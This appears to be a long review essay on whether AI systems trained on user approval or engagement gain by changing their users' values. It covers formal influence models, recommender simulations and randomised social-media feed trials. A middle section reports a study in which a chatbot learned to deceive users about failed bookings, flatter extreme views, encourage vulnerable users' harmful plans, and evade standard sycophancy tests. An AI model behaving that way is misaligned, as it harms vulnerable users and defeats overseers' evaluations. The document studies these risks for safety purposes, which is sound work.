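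The review of longitudinal value studies mentions preliminary experiments in which interventions changed the values of people who had not asked to change. In one, which Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv published in 2014, students did exercises that led them to persuade themselves that helping others is important. Benevolence became more important to them, and the effect lasted at least four weeks. The method resembles the choice blindness experiments, in which people moved towards positions they had argued for. However, four weeks is short compared with the eight years of Vecchione and colleagues' study, and most people already rate benevolence highly and would be happy to value it more.

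### How much people expect to change

People seem to underestimate how much they will change. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported what they called the end of history illusion, using surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants described their personality, values or tastes at the time and ten years earlier, while others predicted what theirs would be in ten years. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. In one study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago now.

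This compares people's predictions of how much they will change with their memories of how much they have changed, and the memories may be wrong. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (Guo and Spina, 2019) cites research in which students criticised their past selves and so saw an improvement that had not taken place. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their modest forecasts could be about right.

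Guo and Spina's own studies suggest that the illusion is not universal. British students remembered their values changing by an average of 1.61 points over the past ten years, on a scale from −1 to 7, and expected a change of 1.09 over the next ten. Chinese students in Macau remembered and expected about the same amount of change (1.18 and 1.10). Guo and Spina's explanation is that the past feels closer to Chinese students, so they assume that less has happened since. The students in both groups were mostly around 20, so they had been children ten years earlier and had good reason to remember a large change. This could explain the British result without any illusion, but then the Chinese students should have shown the same pattern.

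People may also know something about how personality changes with age. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years, and expected neither trait to change over the next ten. This roughly matches how these traits develop on average, growing more in youth than later. Such knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the answers of the 60-year-olds in the original surveys, whose adolescence was long past.

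Wright and colleagues avoided the problem of memory by asking about people in general. They had 887 Americans rate how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants rated all of the Big Five traits among the seven most stable characteristics. In the panels, however, the Big Five changed about as much as characteristics such as self-esteem and life satisfaction, which participants had expected to change more. The rating scale ran from 0 to 11 with no units, so the comparison shows only that participants underestimated how much the traits change relative to the other characteristics. The researchers suggest the widespread belief in a true self as one explanation.

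Ruth's testimony would therefore be weak evidence of whether she had changed. In March she might say she is the same person because she overlooked a change, or say the assistant has transformed her because she misremembers who she was in September. A questionnaire she filled out in September would be better evidence.

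## Why a system trained on approval or engagement can gain by changing its users

Most adults' values and traits change slowly, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from years when few people talked to software that learned from their reactions. The way developers train such software is one reason to think its effects might differ. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) and later helped put it into mathematical form. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) summarises it: if developers simply optimise a system to satisfy people's future preferences, it will tend to influence those preferences so that they become easier to satisfy.

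Suppose a company trains Ruth's assistant on her thumbs-up ratings. Her ratings might rise because the advice gets better, because she comes to overestimate it, or because she comes to want something the assistant can easily provide. Helping a teacher become a good head of department takes years, and much of what she needs to hear is unwelcome. Helping her feel content with her current job is much easier. An assistant whose users all drifted towards contentment might get more approval than one whose users stayed ambitious, even if its answers were no better.

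A system can learn to change its users without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to come before a high reward. Similarly, a pub landlord who keeps ordering whichever snacks go with the most drink sales may end up selling very salty crisps without ever thinking about thirst.

A system trained on approval or engagement can gain by changing its users only if its behaviour can change them and its training counts what they do after they have changed.

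### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the action leads to a new state, perhaps partly by chance. A reward function, which never changes, scores each step. Training searches for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score.

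Carroll and colleagues drop that last assumption. In their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, the person whose judgements supply the reward can change, and the system's actions can change her:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

S is the set of states of the outside world and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of the person's possible "cognitive states". Each cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how she judges an action, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. R_θ is her reward function in θ, so the same action can be worth 10 to her in one cognitive state and −100 in another. T gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action.

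This makes it possible to define influence. Let π be the system's policy, let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing, and let H be the horizon, meaning the number of steps that count. The system influences the person if

$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_0)$$

In words, her states of mind are likely to develop differently with the system than without it. This is close to an induced preference shift, except that θ covers more than preferences. An incentive to influence exists when every policy with the highest possible score changes her in this way. The definition is meant to include side effects, so it can apply to a system that doesn't represent anyone's preferences.

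The paper's main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it once makes him a believer, and one step without it changes him back. People don't change that fast, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple. The rewards are as follows.

| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | −100 | +10 |
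| Bob as a believer | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment, as a feed does when it counts his clicks:

$$U = R_{\theta_0}(a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(a_1) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(a_{H-1})$$

Here a₀ is the system's first action and θ₀ is Bob's state of mind at that step, and so on up to the last step.

If the system always does nothing, Bob stays as he was and the total reward is 10H. If it always shows him conspiracy content, the reward is −100 for the first step and 100 for each later step, so the total is 100H − 200. Doing nothing gives the higher total over two steps (20 versus 0), but influence gives the higher total over three steps (100 versus 30) and over ten (800 versus 100).

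By his original values, Bob would score those ten steps at −1,000 in total. The total is 800 instead because he scores every step after the first by his changed values.

The result depends on the scores. If the believer gave conspiracy content only 10 points, the total for always showing it would be 10H − 110, which is less than 10H however long the horizon. Influence raises the total only if the changed person gives higher scores than the original one did. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases in which a person can change once and cannot change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, influence becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough, because the reward lost in changing the person is fixed while the gain keeps growing.

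Bob's enjoyment of his new beliefs justifies giving them to him only if 100 points from one Bob can make up for −100 from another, which philosophers and economists dispute. Carroll and colleagues also give an example in which this justification is much weaker. A person starts out giving 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Once changed, she gives 25 and 20. Both versions of her would rather be left alone. Yet leaving her alone for ten steps earns only 50 points, while influencing her for nine steps and then leaving her alone earns 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185. The best-scoring policy does what neither version of her wants, only because the changed version gives both actions higher scores.

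### Which Bob the system should please

One remedy is to score every step by what the person wanted at the start, so that the system gains nothing by making him easier to please. This works well if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, because the highest-scoring policy is then to leave him alone. But if he is already a believer when the company learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he loses interest by chance, the system scores highest by turning him back into a believer, whatever he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will probably say that he wants more of the same.

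Scoring a system by its users' initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant serving this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it is still scored by the preferences he had before he tried.

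The paper compares eight objectives and finds faults in all of them.

| Objective | How it scores the system | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By what the person wants at each step | Can reward making her easier to please |
| Final reward | By what she wants at the end | Ignores any objection she had before she changed |
| Initial reward | By what she wanted at the start | Can lock in old wants, or leave her miserable in pursuit of them |
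| Natural shifts | By what she would have wanted without the system | Gives up on helping her wants improve beyond that, and would still make Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | By what she wants at each step, provided that her wants develop as they would have without the system | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | By what she wants now, counting only the next step | Can still favour influence that works at once, and makes the system less capable |
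| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | By whether every possible version of her rates the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Often permits nothing else |

The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues devised, also requires that no other acceptable policy be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. It has some appeal in their example of Taylor, who cannot choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they entered, but every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant is allowed to encourage either one. Ruth's case is probably harder. If she would be horrified, as head of department, at the thought of having stayed in the classroom, and equally horrified, as a classroom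 teacher, at the thought of having left, the assistant is not allowed to push her either way.

Another of the paper's examples suggests that if researchers find a ninth objective without these faults, it won't be by improving the formula. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she values a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. These are the same numbers as Bob's, but many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the feed should leave Bob alone. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

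The difference between the two cases seems to be a meta-preference. Even on the sofa, Diana may wish she were someone who liked exercise, while Bob has no wish to become a believer. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such preferences directly, and they suggest letting people score the change from one state of mind to another. That would probably help with Bob and Diana, but it would help less with Ruth if her view of her ambition had changed along with the ambition, because she might then give the change a high score.

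### From simulated feeds to simulated conversations

Before the 2024 paper, some of the same researchers built a simulation to see what training would do. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), a simulated feed offers items to simulated users, who choose among them with a version of the Boltzmann formula. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and all the users start near 130 degrees. At each step, they move towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy better, while still giving some weight to their current ones. The researchers also made users choose more predictably in some parts of the circle than in others. Predictable users engage more, because the feed can more reliably offer them what they will pick.

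One feed was trained to maximise only the next reaction, and another to maximise engagement over the whole sequence. The long-term feed moved users' tastes away from where they started and clustered them in a single region. The next-reaction feed had the same effect, but much more weakly. With a random feed, which represented having no recommender, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

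The researchers then measured how much users would value the items they had chosen under three sets of preferences. They also trained a third feed with a penalty for shifting users' tastes away from their initial tastes or from those they would have developed with the random feed.

| Total engagement, judged by | Next-reaction feed | Long-term feed | Long-term feed with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
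| Users' current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term feed looks best in the top row, the only row a company could readily observe. Its selections had negative value when judged by what users wanted at the start, or by what they would have wanted with a random feed.

The penalised feed did well in the lower two rows largely because the researchers trained it on them, so its loss of engagement is more informative. It produced 30% less engagement than the ordinary long-term feed, but only 8% less than the next-reaction feed. The researchers describe the 30% difference as slight, though a company that sells advertising might not consider it so. The method also worked when the feed learned from a model of users built only from records of what they had seen and chosen, which real companies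 have.

Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-term feed would act on its incentive to manipulate. Their experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a feed that exploits such an incentive where one exists. Studies of real feeds are needed to establish how often they have one, and whether real tastes move like points on a circle, as they do in the experiment.

By 2024 the concern had spread to chatbots. Many language models learn from the ratings of paid annotators, but companies had become interested in training on feedback from ordinary users, which is free and plentiful. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models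 played the users and rated its responses with the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers retrained the chatbot to produce more responses like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones.

They used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs again. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
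- When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.
- Some users were undecided about a harmful act, such as trying a cigarette for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

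These habits appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, acquired similar ones.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers varied the proportion who did. The vulnerable users had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging them. The rest were independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while it behaved well with everybody else. The same thing happened when the descriptions of these users did not say they were gullible, so the chatbot could evidently pick up on other cues.

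Averages can miss this problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted the vulnerable 2% of users. A company that checked a thousand random conversations would find about twenty with vulnerable users, and might attribute the model's behavior in them to chance.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot then stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice.

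When the researchers let the chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Such reasoning is not a reliable guide to why a model produces an answer, so it is weak evidence about intention, but the argument from incentives doesn't depend on intention.

These results are only indirect evidence on whether AI changes what people want. The users in the therapy chats already wanted to do something harmful, and the political users already held their views. The chatbot found people whose existing wants it could flatter, so it did not have to change them. In the booking conversations, it mostly gave people a false belief. Only the undecided users behaved differently because of what the chatbot told them, and the researchers call that part of the set-up unrealistic. Even there, the experiment measured a choice, and simulated users have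 no settled values to compare before and after.

More recent work has turned from systems that push people somewhere new to assistants that hold them where they are. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a mathematical study from Google DeepMind, model people whose circumstances keep changing and who gradually adjust their values to fit. Each person has an assistant that builds up a picture of her values from her past and pulls her towards it. In the simplest version, with one person and steady change, her values end up behind her circumstances by a distance of

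$$\text{lag} = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\, v$$

Here v is how far her circumstances move in each step, and w is how quickly she adapts to them. λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of her, and α is how strongly it pulls her towards that picture. With the study's standard settings (0.1 for both α and λ, and 0.05 for w), she lags by 40 steps' worth of change. The lag would be 20 with no pull from the assistant and 120 with α at 0.5.

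She may have trouble noticing the pull. However strong it is, the distance between her values and the assistant's picture of them settles at v/λ, or ten steps' worth of change. The assistant seems to understand her equally well in every case because it keeps her values close to its old picture of them.

In the model, people use an assistant less when its picture of them is no longer accurate, but sycophancy can hide the mismatch. If the distance between that picture and the person were 0.8, the chance that the person uses the assistant would be 4% under the standard settings and 73% with sycophancy at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

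This is another example of lock-in, similar to Schiller and colleagues' worry about an assistant that keeps a person's wants artificially stable. But Tomašev and colleagues have no human data. They assume the assistant's pull in their model, and the lag follows almost directly from that assumption. Their result makes the worry more precise, but it isn't evidence that real assistants slow changes in what people want.

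### Whether the training looks far enough ahead

A good reply to Russell's argument is that many real systems are not optimised over a long enough period for it to apply. According to Carroll and colleagues, most recommenders in use in 2024 optimised only the immediate reaction, and standard reinforcement learning from human feedback treats each answer as a separate task. If only the next step counts, showing Bob conspiracy content scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10, so the system does nothing. Likewise, if training counts only Ruth's rating of tonight's answer, the system gains nothing in November by changing her ambitions so that she is easier to please in March.

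Russell's argument applies much more directly to training on users' own ratings, clicks or return visits than to training on paid annotators' ratings. Changing Ruth does not make an annotator who has never met her easier to please. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

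However, a system that looks only one step ahead can still gain from some kinds of influence. Such a feed will favour clickbait, which gets a click now and disillusions the user later. A system can also gain because people rate an answer after reading it, so if the answer changes what they want, the rating reflects their new wants. In Bob's case, the system would then earn 100 for a single showing and only 10 for doing nothing.

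A longer horizon can remove some of these incentives. YouTube explored using one partly to reduce clickbait, since the damage to users' trust shows up in later visits. But a horizon long enough for a system to learn to avoid clickbait may also be long enough for it to learn to make its users form habits. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is safe in general.

A system can also behave as if it were planning far ahead even when its training includes no long-term planning. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video partly by the predicted length of the user's whole session. Suppose a company records how long people stay after each recommendation, trains a model to predict this, and always shows the video with the longest predicted session. It then trains the next version on the records this system produces, and repeats the process. Each version chooses only one video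 at a time, but the records include any effects that earlier choices had on the viewer. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle arrives at the same policy as full long-term reinforcement learning. In practice the predictions contain errors, users and videos keep changing, and companies adjust the rankings for other reasons, so real systems may fall well short of that policy.

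A company's choice between finished versions can likewise reward longer-term effects than the training of either one did. Suppose a company trains two assistants only on the next response, gives each to half its users for three months, and keeps the one with more returning users. If one assistant happens to leave people slightly more dependent on it, or more content to stay at home, it has an advantage in that comparison, even though neither assistant was trained to have that effect.

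This selection is crude, though, because it compares a few versions on one or two numbers, and a version can also bring people back by being a better assistant. It seems unlikely to produce a skill as specific as persuading chemistry teachers not to seek promotion. If it changes people at all, it will probably favour broad effects that work on many users at once, and rank-order stability can't detect those shared shifts.

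There is little direct evidence on longer horizons. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to produce more harmful behaviour, which may be right, but they have not yet shown it.

### Whether people would move as the models assume

Bob changes his mind in one step, but most adults' values barely change in a year. The argument can allow for slower change, but the more stable people's values are, the more steps training has to take into account before changing them raises the total score. Suppose Bob converted only after fifty showings, and each showing lost 100 points. The total would be 100H − 10,000, where H is the number of steps counted, and influencing him would score higher than doing nothing only if training took at least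 112 steps into account, compared with three in the original example. The evidence for stable values therefore counts against Russell's argument but doesn't refute it, because people differ and a system needs only some users it can change.

It is also doubtful that the simulated users resemble people, since language models playing gullible patients may be far easier to exploit than real ones. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small minority of real users to give exploitable feedback, which is plausible. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback from human evaluators taught models to mislead people about whether an answer was correct. This makes it more credible that real people's ratings can reward deception. But the experiment concerned people's beliefs about an answer, so it doesn't show that such training can change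 what they want.

The same caution applies to the best-known failure in a released product, an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. The episode shows that a widely used assistant can flatter its users. But a flatterer usually praises what people already want, so a sycophantic assistant might leave its users' wants unchanged or even strengthen them. Only studies of users can show how such an assistant affects them.

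The formal argument differs most from the shaping view in its symbol θ, which stands for preferences, beliefs and moods together. Bob may have acquired a new taste for conspiracy theories, or he may want the truth as much as ever and have new beliefs about where to find it. In the second case, Stigler and Becker could say that his tastes never changed. Carroll and colleagues accept that it would be odd to call a mere change of belief a change in preferences, but they leave their model neutral on the point because current methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate the two.

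Training on approval can't separate them either. A thumbs up from Ruth counts the same whether the assistant has changed her values, misinformed her about the headship or caught her in a good mood. If all three earn the same reward, training will tend to favor whichever is easiest to bring about, and beliefs and moods are usually much easier to change than values.

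## Whether engagement-driven feeds change wants or only behaviour

Feeds are the best place to look for such effects in real people, because companies have trained them on users' reactions for well over a decade and researchers have run randomised trials on them with thousands of participants at a time.

Feeds change what people do. In late 2020, researchers working with Meta replaced the usual ranked feed with a chronological one, newest posts first, for some Facebook and Instagram users. According to the press release in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more.

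Evidence that feeds change behaviour is compatible with the stability view. A supermarket sells more chocolate if it puts the bars next to the till, but the customers liked chocolate before they came in. Likewise, a feed may reveal wants people already have, or exploit moments when their self-control is weak. Evidence for the shaping view would have to show that people come to want or care about different things, and that they still do after they put the phone down.

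Most of the trials measured political attitudes, which are only a rough guide to what people want. The usual measure is affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Participants typically rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Dislike of the other party might be a basic attitude, or it might depend on beliefs about what its supporters are like. Opinions about which issues matter most are closer to values, and party loyalty is closer to identity.

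### Trials that found almost no change

In the chronological feed experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), the new feed showed people more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources over three months. It did not significantly change their affective polarisation, polarisation on issues or political knowledge. However, people might use the time they save to watch cable television, which can also be polarising, as Neil Malhotra points out in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*.

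A companion experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months around the 2020 US election. For half of them, the researchers cut content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics from about 54% of what they saw to 36%. None of the eight main attitudes changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. Seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03. Participants also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which suggests that they still wanted such posts after three months of seeing fewer of them.

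Deactivating accounts also had little or no effect on people's political views or their opinion of the other party. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users for *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, and had a random subset deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. Presidential elections may be an unusually hard test, though. In an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Gentzkow suggests that social media could have more influence where people's views are less entrenched.

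Experiments on video recommendations give researchers more control but are less realistic. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in all. In the first three, each participant watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. One version of the site recommended two videos from each side, while the other recommended three from the same side as the last video and one from the opposite side.

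Conservatives who got the slanted menu chose 12 percentage points fewer liberal videos than conservatives who got the balanced menu, and liberals who got it chose 6 points more. But the difference in menus would have shifted even random choices by about 12 points, so the change in viewing doesn't require any change in taste. Under both menus, people with strong views also chose videos from their own side about 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict, as a defender of stability would expect.

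Attitudes barely changed. The researchers scored them from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and among conservatives in the gun control experiment the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) reached no higher than 0.04. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where the slanted menu moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. In the fourth experiment, which tested the "rabbit hole" theory, people given increasingly extreme videos ended up with much the same views as people whose videos stayed equally extreme throughout.

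The average session lasted 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with the time people spend on YouTube in a year. These results count against the idea that a slanted feed quickly converts many people, but not against slower change.

### Trials on X that found a change

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that had more success by targeting the posts most likely to cause hostility. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. It used a language model to find posts that expressed, for example, hatred of the other party or support for political violence. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week,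 it moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the other experiment, people who saw more hostile posts felt 2.5 degrees colder than their control group did (−4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

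The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the experiment did not measure how long the change lasted. Participants' anger and sadness also changed while they scrolled, but the researchers found no such effect in the final survey. The change in warmth may also have depended on what participants came to believe. The added posts matched the participant's own politics, and someone who reads for a week that her opponents are enemies of democracy may like them less because she now believes it.

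*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the algorithm as X ran it. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between its ranked "For you" feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 Americans to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Because 24% of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

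The results below are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. On the political questions, positive numbers mean a more conservative or pro-Kremlin view.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04, not significant |
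| Investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00, not significant |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01, not significant |
| All views on policy and current events | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative, but switching it off didn't make them more liberal. The "off" comparison included about three times as many people as the "on" one, so a small sample doesn't explain the second result.

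Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to changes in whom people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Long-time users of the algorithm would already follow accounts it had helped them choose, so switching it off would not fully remove its influence on what they saw. This may also explain why the chronological feed had no effect on political attitudes in the Meta experiment.

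The asymmetry is a problem for the version of the stability view in which people go back to their old behaviour once their old circumstances return. But those circumstances have not returned if the list of accounts is still there. An experiment that switched off the algorithm and also cleared the list could show whether people's views depend on what they keep seeing.

People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who kept the default; for example, they were slightly older and better educated. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for personality. The effects also seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. So the algorithm may have strengthened leanings people already had.

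Policy priorities are the study's closest measure of what people care about, because participants ranked the issues they wanted politicians to deal with. But someone who reads about crime every day may rank it first because she believes it is rising, even if she cares about safety only as much as before. Party loyalty, the outcome closest to identity, didn't change. The researchers suggest in a University of St.Gallen summary that political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

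*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial, which used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The researchers tested five alternative rankings, including one that promoted compassionate or curious posts and demoted insulting ones, and one that added news from reliable sources. Together, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side or well-being.

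This is a small effect for such a long trial. If feeds changed people steadily, a few months should have a much larger effect than the one week in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, which produced a shift of about 2 degrees. The two trials changed different posts, and Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on computers, not phones. Even so, the comparison gives no sign that the effect builds up over time.

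The trials on X and the Meta trials also conflict less than they seem, because an effect of 0.027 standard deviations is well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out. A fair reading of them all is that changing a feed for weeks or months can shift adults' political feelings and opinions a little, and that nobody has shown it changes their deeper loyalties.

### When people's clicks and wishes disagree

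Researchers have also asked whether users want what their feeds show them. In an audit of Twitter in early 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed 806 users the tweets selected for them by its engagement-based algorithm, along with the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selections overall, but they did not prefer its political tweets, which also left them feeling worse about people on the other political side.

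Some people use a platform every day but would rather be without it. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American university students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. On average, they wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram if everyone else stayed on. But they were willing to pay $28 and $10 respectively to have everyone, including themselves, deactivate. The researchers estimated that TikTok's existence made 64% of its active users worse off.

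This doesn't mean the students were addicted or confused. If all of Ruth's friends make plans on an app, she has a good reason to use it, even if she would prefer that none of them did. She wants to use it only because her friends do, so this instrumental preference would disappear if they left. The platform has changed what she has reason to do without necessarily changing anything she values for its own sake.

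Time away also seems to make people slightly happier. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) found that six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations compared with one week off. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* repeated the deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. It combined its result with earlier ones and estimated a gain of 0.05 in well-being.

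The gap between what users click on and what they say they want is a sign that their wants have not fully followed their behaviour. If engagement training had made people easier to please, as the formal argument predicts it might, users would by now approve of what their feeds show them. Critics of social media often cite such findings as evidence that feeds have taken control of what people want, but in this respect the findings suggest the opposite.

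A gap between what users say they want and what they do on a feed is only partial evidence that the feed hasn't changed their wants. Their wants may have moved part of the way towards their behaviour, and a user whose tastes had changed completely would report no gap. Stated wants are also an imperfect standard, since some people say they want documentaries but enjoy quiz shows more.

### A habit, a temptation and a new want

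A person might spend an hour a day on an app because she enjoys it, because she has got into the habit, or because she can't resist it. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song separated these in *Digital Addiction* (2022). A much simplified version of their model is

$$x_t = a + k\,x_{t-1} + g$$

Here x is the number of minutes a day someone spends on the app in a given period, say three weeks, and xₜ₋₁ is the number for the period before. The app's basic appeal, a, would apply even if she had never used it. The strength of habit, k, is how much past use adds to present use. Temptation, g, is the extra minutes she spends in the moment but would not have chosen in advance.

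Suppose that for Ruth a is 30, k is 0.5 and g is 20 (the numbers are invented). Her use settles at 100 minutes, because 30 + 0.5 × 100 + 20 = 100. If she could bind herself in advance, she would plan on 80 minutes for the next period. Keeping to such plans would also weaken the habit, so her use would eventually settle at 60. Temptation therefore accounts for 40 of her 100 minutes, 20 directly and 20 through the habit it strengthens.

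A researcher could measure the habit by paying her to stay off the app for one period. Her use would then rise from 50 minutes a day to 75 and then to about 88 as the habit returned. The researcher could measure temptation by offering her a tool to limit her future use and seeing whether she takes it. A new basic preference would be a rise in *a*. She would plan to spend more time on the app, would not want to limit the extra minutes, and would still want them after a break long enough for the habit to fade.

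The economists did roughly this with about 2,000 American smartphone users in 2020. They paid some participants to cut down on social media, web browsing and YouTube for three weeks, which reduced their use by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps less than the control group, by 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day over the three weeks after that. Other participants received a tool for limiting their own use, which reduced it by 22 minutes a day even though they weren't paid to set limits. The researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

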